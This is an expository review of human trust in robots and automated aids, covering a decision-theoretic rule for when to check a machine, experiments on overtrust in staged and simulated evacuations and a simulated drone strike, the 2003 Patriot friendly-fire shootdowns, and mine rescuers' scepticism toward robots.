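A good check can make a robot worth using when its reliability alone would not. With the 90 per cent robot at L = 1,000, the expected loss is 100 for relying on the robot unchecked and 70 for acting alone. A check that catches 80 per cent of the robot's errors cuts the loss from those errors to 20, and adding 5 for the check itself brings the total to 25.

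The check is worth making when the error rate is above k/(dL). For this check, that threshold is 6.25 per cent at L = 100 but only 0.625 per cent at L = 1,000, so the operator needs much better evidence before she can safely stop checking at the higher loss. After a rover succeeded sixty times in a row, the best estimate of its failure rate was still about 1.6 per cent, which might justify skipping the check when the loss is 100 but not 1,000.

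d may be close to zero if the firefighter only looks again at the thermal image that misled the rover, and close to 1 if she opens the door. k may rise with L, because delay in a fire can be lethal. If a check adds one percentage point to the chance of the full loss, then k = 0.01L. L then cancels out, and the check is worthwhile only if (1 − p)d is more than 0.01, however high the stakes are.

People who check a robot's decisions can also overrule correct ones. If they overrule a fraction f of its correct decisions, and each wrong correction causes a loss L, checking is worthwhile only when [(1 − p)d − pf]L > k. For example, an operator might catch 80 per cent of the errors made by a robot that is right 98 per cent of the time, but wrongly overrule 2 per cent of its correct decisions. In every 1,000 decisions, she would prevent 16 errors and introduce nearly 20. Her checks would do more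 harm than good at any stakes, and the net harm would grow with L.

### A virtual fall from 70 metres

People might check more when a mistake could hurt them, even though they don't work through this algebra. The psychologists Hoesterey and Onnasch tested this in virtual reality with 65 participants. Each played the operator of a transmitter station on another planet. In every round, a capsule carried them to a frozen "information cloud" in a transparent mast, and they had to walk out along a ramp to reset it.

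The planet had seven possible atmospheric conditions, and six of them would damage the ramp unless the participant first coated it with the right alloy. After a wrong choice, the ramp began to crack. Anyone who didn't get back to the capsule quickly fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. Participants crossed the ramp by walking through the laboratory. They worked in blocks of four rounds, alternating between half a metre and 70 metres above the ground.

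Participants could measure electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity to identify the atmosphere. An automated aid showed 31 of them only whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, so they still needed the readings to finish the diagnosis. For the other 34, the aid proposed a complete diagnosis and the alloy to mix. They could follow it without taking any readings, although the researchers had told everyone to verify the aid for their own safety. The aid was always right, but participants knew only that it was "very reliable".

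Stated trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights, but participants took more of the necessary readings at 70 metres. The difference came mainly from those whose aid proposed a decision. They also slowed down, from an average of 38.7 seconds a round near the ground to 42.6 seconds at height. They checked less as the experiment went on, though the decline was much smaller at 70 metres. Even at that height, they took fewer of the necessary readings than the people with the simpler aid.

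Their behaviour changed in the direction the checking rule recommends. The aid was the same at both heights, so there was no reason to think it less capable at 70 metres, but a mistake seemed to have worse consequences there and a check took no more effort. The people with the simpler aid couldn't change their behaviour as much, because they had to take readings to finish the task, so their steady behaviour doesn't mean they were indifferent to the height.

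Because the aid never failed, the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would have caught errors, or what participants would have done after a failure. Each check only confirmed that the aid was right, which may be why people checked less. Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded three people who had never checked the aid. Excluding outliers can be justified, but these three were the clearest examples of the behaviour that would worry a safety officer.

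The danger was simulated, and participants could end it by taking off the headset. Hoesterey and Onnasch cite earlier studies in which people reacted to virtual heights, physically and psychologically, in similar ways to real ones. Their own participants rated the ramp as riskier at 70 metres, but not as extremely risky, and this rating fell during the session. A fire crew might also get used to danger over the years. If how much the crew checks depends on how dangerous the work feels, it will then check less, even though an error would be just as deadly as before.

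It is also uncertain how far people's behaviour towards virtual robots carries over to real ones. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites one comparison that found no significant difference in trust between virtual and real settings, and another in which trusting behaviour converged after people spent time with the robot. It describes the question as open for teams with several robots. Even if people trust virtual and real robots equally, they might respond differently to virtual and real danger.

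### Earlier experiments that seemed to disagree

Before the virtual-reality study, experiments on risk had produced results that were hard to reconcile. In 2010 Perkins and colleagues gave people an automated route-planning aid and varied the driving hazards described in a cover story. People relied less on the aid when the hazards were greater.

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, seemed to find the opposite. Their 40 participants chose a route for a military convoy using an automated map and advice from a human aid. When the risk of attack was high, participants relied less on the human, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Participants did not report any difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

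However, the high-risk scenario differed from the others in more than its risk. Hoesterey and Onnasch note that the human gave no reasons for his advice, which in that scenario always contradicted the record of earlier attacks. Participants may have rejected him because his advice looked wrong.

In a 2016 study, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues adapted the convoy task for 126 students. The map showed where bombs had exploded and which areas the enemy held, while an intelligence officer recommended a different route in a video. Students who thought the situation was riskier reported more trust in the officer but no more trust in the map. They didn't follow one source significantly more often than the other.

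The follow-up does not clearly contradict the original result. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and observed what people did, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked people afterwards how risky the task had felt and compared those ratings with the trust people reported. A student impressed by the officer's warning might have rated the risk higher for that reason.

The threshold may explain why risk could push people either towards automation or away from it. As L grows, differences in accuracy matter more than differences in effort, so people should move towards whichever source they believe is more accurate. In a route-planning task that may be their own judgement, and in a convoy task it may be a map full of recorded attacks. We may not be able to say whether people rely on automation more under risk unless we know what else they could rely on.

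Chancey and Handley (2016) asked in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* whether risk affects the link between trust and behaviour. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system warned them of problems. The system was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and it tended either to raise false alarms or to miss real problems. People in the high-risk group learned that performing poorly would keep them in the experiment longer without extra pay.

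In this kind of research, "compliance" means responding when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" means only carrying on when the system is silent. False alarms affected compliance, and misses affected reliance. The researchers then tested whether trust explained these effects, for example whether false alarms made people trust the system less and therefore ignore it. Particular components of trust linked false alarms to behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. Chancey's dissertation on the experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), also reports that participants said they trusted the more reliable system more.

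This result suggests that trust may predict behaviour poorly in an experiment where nothing is at stake. A participant who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway to save effort, since a mistake has no consequences for her. Two earlier studies, by Bustamante and by Wiczorek and Manzey, did not vary the risk and also found that trust did not explain how people responded to an aid's errors. But Chancey and Handley's high-risk group stood to lose only some spare time, so the result is weak evidence of how trust affects the behaviour of people who might die.

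The trust people report seems to respond weakly to risk. In 2020, Sato and colleagues told participants they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, and found no overall change in trust, only a slight rise under heavy workload. Satterfield's *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* reports mixed evidence that trust falls as risk rises, and clearer evidence that it falls after people see automation fail in training.

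A review by Stuck and Tomlinson helps explain these findings by separating situational risk from relational risk. For a firefighter, the danger of the burning building is situational, while the danger of depending on a particular rover is relational. The review found that situational risk affects how people behave towards automation, and that relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. A hotter fire gives the firefighter more reason to check the rover, but it should lower her trust in the rover only if the rover performs worse in heat.

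### Later tests with injuries, money and wrong advice

Whether the stakes involve people or property makes a large difference. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), 43 people each made 108 decisions about moving a package through a warehouse, a city or a hospital. They chose between an automated vehicle that was 60, 80 or 100 per cent reliable and manual delivery, which never failed. The researchers kept the expected profits of the two options within 10 per cent of each other.

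Participants delegated 73 per cent of the tasks when an accident could damage someone else's property, but only 36 per cent when it could injure people. The lower figure is close to what the rule would give. Manual delivery was always safe, so anyone who gave great weight to injuries should have delegated only to the perfectly reliable vehicle, which was available in a third of the tasks.

However, the average doesn't show which vehicles participants chose. A general reluctance to let machines near people could produce the same 36 per cent. The rule also doesn't explain why participants delegated less when only the vehicle was at risk (64 per cent) than when other people's property was. And the injured people were only numbers on a counter, so participants expressed a moral preference without facing the moral consequences of hurting anyone.

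*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment in which higher stakes made people slower but no better. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI system that was correct on 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but needed 90 per cent accuracy to keep all of it.

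Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more critical of the AI. The high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group over decisions made with AI support, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. Both groups reported the same level of trust. In the low-stakes group, taking longer was associated with keeping a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. Higher stakes weakened this association and may have reversed it, perhaps because people who felt unsure deferred to the AI to share the responsibility.

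The effect on overreliance was modest, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt higher to participants. If the result is sound, it may differ from Hoesterey and Onnasch's because their participants could use the extra time to take a reading that settled the question, while Johnson's could only look at the same picture for longer. In terms of the checking rule, d was close to 1 on the ramp and perhaps close to zero for a difficult picture. A firefighter who opens the door is checking more as Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants did, but if she only stares at her tablet, she is more like Johnson's.

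People on a mission can often also admit that nobody knows. A firefighter can report a room as unsearched and leave it for another crew. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option using film trivia questions that their AI system almost always answered incorrectly. In one of their experiments, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer.

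People with access to AI were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. They declined 8 per cent of the questions, up from 2 per cent, but people playing for the same money without AI declined 41 per cent. Under these payoffs, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so the participants with AI lost money by answering so often.

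In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically, as a rover's marks appear on a map. With money at stake, people declined to answer 7 per cent of the questions when they saw advice and 39 per cent when they did not. A rover that assigns some mark to every room might therefore discourage crew members from reporting that they don't know. But the participants were answering film questions and risking 10-cent losses, so the stakes were far lower than in a fire. The researchers also chose questions that the AI would fail, so the result shows how people handle bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

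In these later tests, higher stakes usually made people slower or more cautious. Higher stakes made their answers more accurate only in the film experiments, perhaps because people relied less on the bad advice. These results don't support the idea that people will judge a machine accurately once enough depends on it.

### Knowing which cases the robot will get wrong

An operator could know the robot's average reliability exactly and still rely on it at the wrong moments. For example, the 90 per cent robot might be right 99 per cent of the time in light smoke and 81 per cent in thick smoke, with the team meeting each equally often. As before, the person is right 95 per cent of the time and acting alone costs 20.

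| Expected loss per decision | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rely on the robot** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Always act alone** | 25 | 70 | 520 |
| **Rely on it only in light smoke** | 13 | 40 | 310 |

At L = 100 the operator gains nothing by distinguishing light smoke from thick, because the robot is good enough for both. At L = 1,000 the distinction saves 30 per decision compared with the best strategy that ignores it, and at L = 10,000 it saves 210. Someone who knows only the 90 per cent average can't get these savings, however accurate that figure is. As the stakes rise, trust needs finer resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of ability.

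Researchers who measure only how often people rely on a machine can miss this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task, to distinguish the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart.

In the example of the robot in the smoke, with L = 1,000, an operator who relies on the robot in three cases out of four, chosen at random, has an expected loss of 92.5. If she relied on it just as often but chose the cases well, her expected loss would be 70. If she also cut her reliance to the ideal half of all cases, it would be 40. Of her avoidable loss of 52.5, 22.5 comes from choosing the wrong cases and 30 from relying on the robot too often. A trainer who persuaded her to use the robot only half the time, without teaching her when, would reduce her expected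 loss by 7.5.

A robot could help by displaying its confidence in each report, but its confidence can be wrong too. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) treats an AI system as confident when its stated probability is above 70 per cent, and separates cases where it is confident and right from cases where it is confident and wrong. Interfaces that adapted to whether the person or the AI was more likely to be correct worked better when the AI's confidence matched its correctness. They would help least when a rover confidently marks an occupied room as clear. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* also traces negative results for the whole team to overconfident, incorrect recommendations.

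The operator's accuracy can also vary from case to case. Smoke that obscures the rover's view will probably obscure hers too. If she is right only 70 per cent of the time in thick smoke, she should rely on the rover there whatever the stakes, since it is right 81 per cent of the time. A crew that has learned to distrust its robot in thick smoke would then be overruling it when their own judgement is worse than the robot's. To avoid that mistake, the crew would have to test both themselves and the rover in smoke.

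## When people trust a robot too much in an emergency

An office worker in a burning building knows far less about a robot meant to lead him out than a firefighter knows about her own rover. He may never have seen a guide robot before, and he has only a few seconds to decide whether to follow it.

People usually overtrust a robot by expecting too much of its abilities. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites a wider definition by the roboticist Alan Wagner and colleagues, in which a person underestimates the chance that the robot will fail, the harm a failure would do, or both. In a fire, an office worker might follow a robot because he assumes that it knows every exit. He might also follow a robot that he considers useless, because he assumes that the fire is only a drill and so underestimates the harm if the robot fails.

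### How overtrust arises

A guide robot in a lobby appears to have official approval. Someone must have put it there, so an office worker may assume that the building's managers tested it and the fire service approved it. He then trusts the robot because he trusts them, whether or not anyone tested it.

Designers want evacuation robots to have some of this authority. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, recommends that they act as authority figures because people are often slow to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. But people may obey an authority's bad instructions just as readily. During the 2001 attack, public address announcements there told people to return to their desks. Wagner's first principle is therefore that an evacuation robot must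 do no harm, and he would rather have no robots than ones that might increase the danger.

Checking a robot's advice also takes time. The office worker could walk to the other exit to see whether it is clear, but if it is blocked he may not get back. Wagner describes evacuees as tense, inattentive and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. But panic is rare in emergencies, and people tend to follow one another out calmly, according to research cited in Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019).

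A robot may also make people feel less responsible for the decision. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests this is one reason people follow faulty robots in danger, and relates it to diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to take responsibility when others could. If a firefighter and her captain see the same "clear" mark, each may leave the checking to the other, and both may assume the rover's supplier has already done it.

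After a system succeeds repeatedly, its operator may pay less attention to it. Researchers call this complacency when the system still needs watching. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish it from automation bias, in which people believe a technology is more capable than it is. A firefighter who no longer looks into rooms marked "clear" on a map is complacent. If she looks, sees a shape on the bed and walks on because the map marks the room "clear", she shows automation bias.

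Complacent operators can also miss the evidence that would correct their complacency. Suppose a rover wrongly classifies ten of 500 rooms, an error rate of 2 per cent. An operator who checks a random tenth of the rooms will find about one of the errors. If she assumes the rover classified every unchecked room correctly, she will estimate the error rate at 0.2 per cent, which seems to justify checking even less.

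### Following a robot out of a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on the subject. Each of the 26 participants first followed a robot through an office building to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It guided half of the participants badly, in some cases going into the wrong room and driving in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

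The participants then closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Nobody had told the participants to expect an emergency. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they came in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

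All 26 people followed the robot, although the researchers had expected those who had seen it perform badly to ignore it. Only 13 people were in that group, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it guide them badly, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows that refusal is uncommon under these conditions, but not that everyone would follow.

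The researchers then tested more obvious failures on 16 other people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another test, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency. Most of them did not leave safely through the door they had come in by. Some went towards the dark room even though furniture blocked it.

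Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. The first 26 all followed it, so 11 of the 16 people in the later tests must have done so. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Those errors seem to have mattered more than errors a few minutes earlier.

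### Other explanations for the result

Following the robot in the main experiment may have been sensible. The robot pointed to a real exit, away from a corridor full of smoke, and someone who didn't trust it at all might have gone the same way. But people usually leave a building by the door they came in through, so without the robot most would probably have tried that door. The test with the dark room gives clearer evidence of a mistake, but it involved only six people.

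The participants may also have overlooked the other way out. According to Wagner's slides, they concentrated on the robot and few of them noticed the exit sign. A bright, moving machine in a smoky corridor can attract attention whether or not people believe in its abilities. In a real fire, this distraction could be just as dangerous as overtrust, but warning people about the robot's error rate wouldn't help them notice the sign.

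Many participants may not have believed the fire was real. They gave it low scores for realism, although they reported more confusion than before. A person who thinks the smoke is part of an experiment sees no risk in entering a dark room, and may do so to be polite or because he thinks the researchers want him to, since they had asked him to follow the robot.

Readers of *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, raised similar objections. One suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told participants to follow it, or that the result reflected how college students behave, since they made up most of the sample. Another argued that finding a meeting room was not the robot's main job, so doing it badly was weak evidence of how well it would guide people in an emergency. This objection is partly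 convincing, since an engineer could program the escape route separately. But both tasks require the robot to find its way around the same building, so its earlier mistakes should still have lowered people's trust somewhat.

In an experiment by Booth and colleagues, summarised in Wagner's slides, a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students did not know they were in an experiment, which makes it harder to attribute all such trust to obedience to researchers. Although they had recently received a security warning, 80 per cent opened the door when the robot had an excuse for entering. Fifteen said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The students may still have acted out of politeness towards the robot, or to avoid an awkward refusal, rather than because they trusted it.

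People may also comply with a robot they don't trust. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants considered the erratic robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but complied just as readily. In the staged fire, by contrast, participants said that they trusted the robot, but they said so after following it and may have been justifying their decision.

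The experiment gives good evidence that people relied on the robot regardless of its earlier mistakes. The evidence that they overtrusted it is weaker, because they could have behaved the same way out of inattention, disbelief or politeness.

### What later evacuation studies found

Computer experiments had suggested that people would be more selective about trusting a robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, simulated an evacuation with a virtual maze in which participants chose whether to use a robot's guidance. According to Georgia Tech's account, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people trust a faulty robot more. On Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual ramp, however, people checked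 their aid more when the danger seemed greater. Unlike the people in the smoky corridor, they had instruments that let them check within seconds whether the aid was right.

Nayyar and Wagner tested 480 people online in a simulated office. A robot took each of them to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight. When the emergency began, they had 40 seconds to get out. The robot led some participants to an exit on the right. Others saw a series of stationary robots, each pointing towards the next. In half the conditions, a crowd of virtual people ran to the left. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robots.

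| Conditions | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| **No crowd, no earlier mistake** | 75% | 27% |
| **No crowd, earlier mistake** | 60% | 19% |
| **Crowd runs the other way, no earlier mistake** | 45% | 2% |
| **Crowd runs the other way, earlier mistake** | 12% | 3% |

A mistake by the leading robot reduced the rate at which participants followed it by 15 percentage points when they were alone and by 33 points when a crowd ran the other way. People may have been more willing to act on their doubts when the crowd offered an alternative. This supports the idea that participants in the staged fire followed the robot partly because they saw no better option. Both exits in the simulation were equally far away, so neither choice was wrong. The experiment therefore measured how much the robot influenced people, but not how often that influence would harm them.

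In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that more people followed a robot when it explained directions that conflicted with the movement of a simulated crowd. An explanation could save people from a crowded exit, or lead them into danger if it is wrong.

Experiments with physical robots have produced very different results. Wagner's review cites a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot influenced only about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow it. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during another experiment, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, alone or in groups, with two designs of robot guidance, and about 95 per cent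 followed the robot. That figure does not measure whether people can tell a good guide from a bad one.

The differences between these studies make it risky to predict behaviour in a fire from behaviour on a screen. Wagner acknowledges that when his laboratory tested its simulation findings physically, the results were mixed. Physical tests also have to convince people they are in danger without endangering them, and rumours about the tests spread quickly at a university.

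Virtual reality may offer a compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which participants meet a real robot, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the same room. The robot shows them around virtual university buildings and makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire breaks out or a gunman attacks, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits.

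In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) use the shooting scenario to test whether people follow the robot only because they see no alternative. Before the attack, the robot tells participants that they can use any exit and has them practise choosing one. During the attack, they see other people escape through nearby exits. For a comparison group, the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers report that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments, but give no figures. They were also adding a suit that causes real pain when a participant suffers a simulated injury, which would give people a reason to avoid a bad choice.

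### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

People may also defer to a robot when someone else is in danger. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants decided whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

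A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot could not process the images, and it disagreed in half of the rounds whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike had caused. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't protect civilians just by never firing. The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was up to the participant.

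| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| **First answers that were correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| **Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time. If their accuracy in those rounds stayed the same, the robot's advice lowered accuracy over the whole task by about nine percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. The online participants were 42 years old on average and deferred to the robot even more than the students did, so youth alone can't explain the result.

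The robot's appearance made little difference. Students who sat near a life-sized humanoid robot reversed their answers no more often than those who saw it projected on a screen. Online, participants reversed 68 per cent of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed, 69 per cent when a talking machine with cameras did, and 65 per cent when the same machine only displayed text. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests they were responding to its supposed ability as well as to social pressure.

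Changing an answer may have been reasonable, given what participants believed. With only two possible answers, someone who is completely unsure should accept advice from any source they expect to be right more than half the time. Students who changed their identifications had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs when the robot disagreed. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They had no evidence for this, but they may have underrated their own memories as well as overrated the robot.

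Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But in twelve rounds, a participant could not easily tell a good robot from a random one. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a typical student in about a third of the rounds, if their errors were independent, and in about one session in six it would disagree in at least half of the rounds.

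The experiments can't show how a trained crew would behave. The participants had no military training, the task did not resemble real target identification, and the researchers did not consider it particularly stressful. A trained analyst would probably know more about her own accuracy and have seen the system's past results. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they don't show that people defer to a robot more than they would to a colleague. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so a machine's advice may be less likely to persuade people to kill than to hold fire.

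### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained soldiers operating the American Patriot air-defence system acted on a wrong machine classification. The Patriot is an automated weapon, not a mobile robot, but its crew must also decide whether to act on what a machine reports. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify approaching objects and display the results as icons on a screen. The system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, as a psychologist who had worked on it explains in an essay for CNAS (2017).

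A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, which summarises the British inquiry, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar, so the soldiers thought they were under attack. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, instantly killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

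Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry:

- how the Patriot's computer classified anti-radiation missiles;
- the rules of engagement for those missiles;
- the crew's firing doctrine and training;
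- the battery's autonomous operation;
- Patriot procedures for identifying friendly aircraft;
- the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment;
- aircraft routing and airspace control;
- orders and instructions.

The computer's classification criteria were badly designed. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, according to an extract from the inquiry summary in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. They were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that engineers should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

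The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic challenge, had probably lost power, though FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The Patriot crew therefore had a wrong classification from their computer and no reply from the aircraft to contradict it. FlightGlobal linked the battery's "autonomous mode" to a problem with its communications equipment. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that the machine fired by itself. Even a very sceptical Patriot crew would have struggled to discover the mistake.

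The inquiry found that the rules of engagement, which allowed the soldiers to fire in self-defence, were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Their training taught them to react quickly and engage early. That makes sense against a real missile, which could kill the crew while they looked for confirmation, but it left them little time to question a false classification. The inquiry did not list the display among its eight factors, but an icon that looks the same for a doubtful match as for a certain one would give a crew no reason to hesitate.

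The soldiers' training may have contributed by leading them to trust the system too much. The Register quotes a description of them as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". Soldiers can rely heavily on a machine because they think it is accurate or because their orders and equipment leave them no alternative. The inquiry's findings fit both explanations, and nobody measured the soldiers' trust at the time. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who misread correct data, the soldiers in Kuwait acted on a wrong classification.

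The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, examined the Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and a failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors.

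The board nevertheless called the Patriot a "substantial success". Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the Patriot appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so about one in five of the targets it destroyed was friendly. Its success against ballistic missiles could easily have made crews too confident in its ability to recognize anti-radiation missiles, which is a different function.

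The army already knew that the Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft. In past exercises and tests it had positively identified too few of them, according to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix the problem. The army had reason to trust the system less, but sent it to war with rules and training that encouraged crews to fire quickly.

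The army briefing recommended operating the Patriot manually. Manual operation lets a soldier refuse to fire, but she still sees the computer's classification of an aircraft on her screen. To make good use of that control, she needs another way to identify the aircraft and enough time to use it.

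## When crews refuse or underuse a robot

Rescue crews usually have more choice than the Patriot soldiers did, because they can leave a robot on the truck and use the methods they already know. Refusing a robot is undertrust only if it would have been good enough for the job, so an observer can't judge a refusal without knowing what the robot could have done in those conditions.

Whether a crew is right to refuse a robot can depend heavily on the site, even for a single model. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, in *Search and Rescue Robotics*, describe a small tracked robot that a team from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) took to a mudslide in La Conchita, California, in January 2005. The team sent it into a crushed house where a search dog had signalled a possible victim. A root in the wet soil pulled off one of its tracks within two minutes. In a second house, thick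 carpet did the same within four minutes. Later that year, after Hurricane Katrina, a Florida rescue team used the same model in an apartment building that was unsafe for people to enter. The robot drove on smooth linoleum there and established that nobody was on the ground floor. A crew would have been right to refuse this robot on muddy ground, but refusing it for the apartment building because it had failed at the mudslide would have been undertrust.

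Crews can also have good reason to refuse a robot that works perfectly. A damaged coal mine may be full of methane, which a spark from the machine could ignite. *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher, 2018) names only one robot that American regulators had approved for use anywhere in an underground coal mine.

### What mine rescuers think of robots

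Mine rescuers are among the most sceptical professionals in this research. Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues (2026), in *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, interviewed ten experts, seven of whom had responded to real mine emergencies. They included trainers, safety officers, engineers and a sales manager for rescue equipment. Each interview lasted about an hour. Two researchers separately labelled the ideas in the transcripts, settled their differences and sorted 75 labels into six themes:

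- maps of the mine;
- gas and other environmental data;
- trust and reliability;
- how often the robot reports, and how far it acts alone;
- the appearance of the interface;
- people's ability to correct and add to the map.

Nearly all the participants gave gas readings the highest priority. Several would accept information from a robot but not decisions. "Data—yes, decision-making—no," one said, and another wanted to control the robot's actions "unless I'm desperate". The most sceptical participant did not trust "anything electronic" and said that even a one per cent failure rate was unacceptable.

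Whether a one per cent failure rate is too high depends on the kind of failure. If a robot visibly breaks down on one mission in a hundred, the rescuers lose some time but are otherwise no worse off than if they had never sent it, unless it blocks the passage. If it reports breathable air in one poisonous tunnel out of a hundred, a rescuer who believes it may take off her breathing apparatus and die. Rescuers would be sensible to get a second air reading before relying on the robot's, but refusing to use the robot at all because it sometimes breaks down would usually be undertrust.

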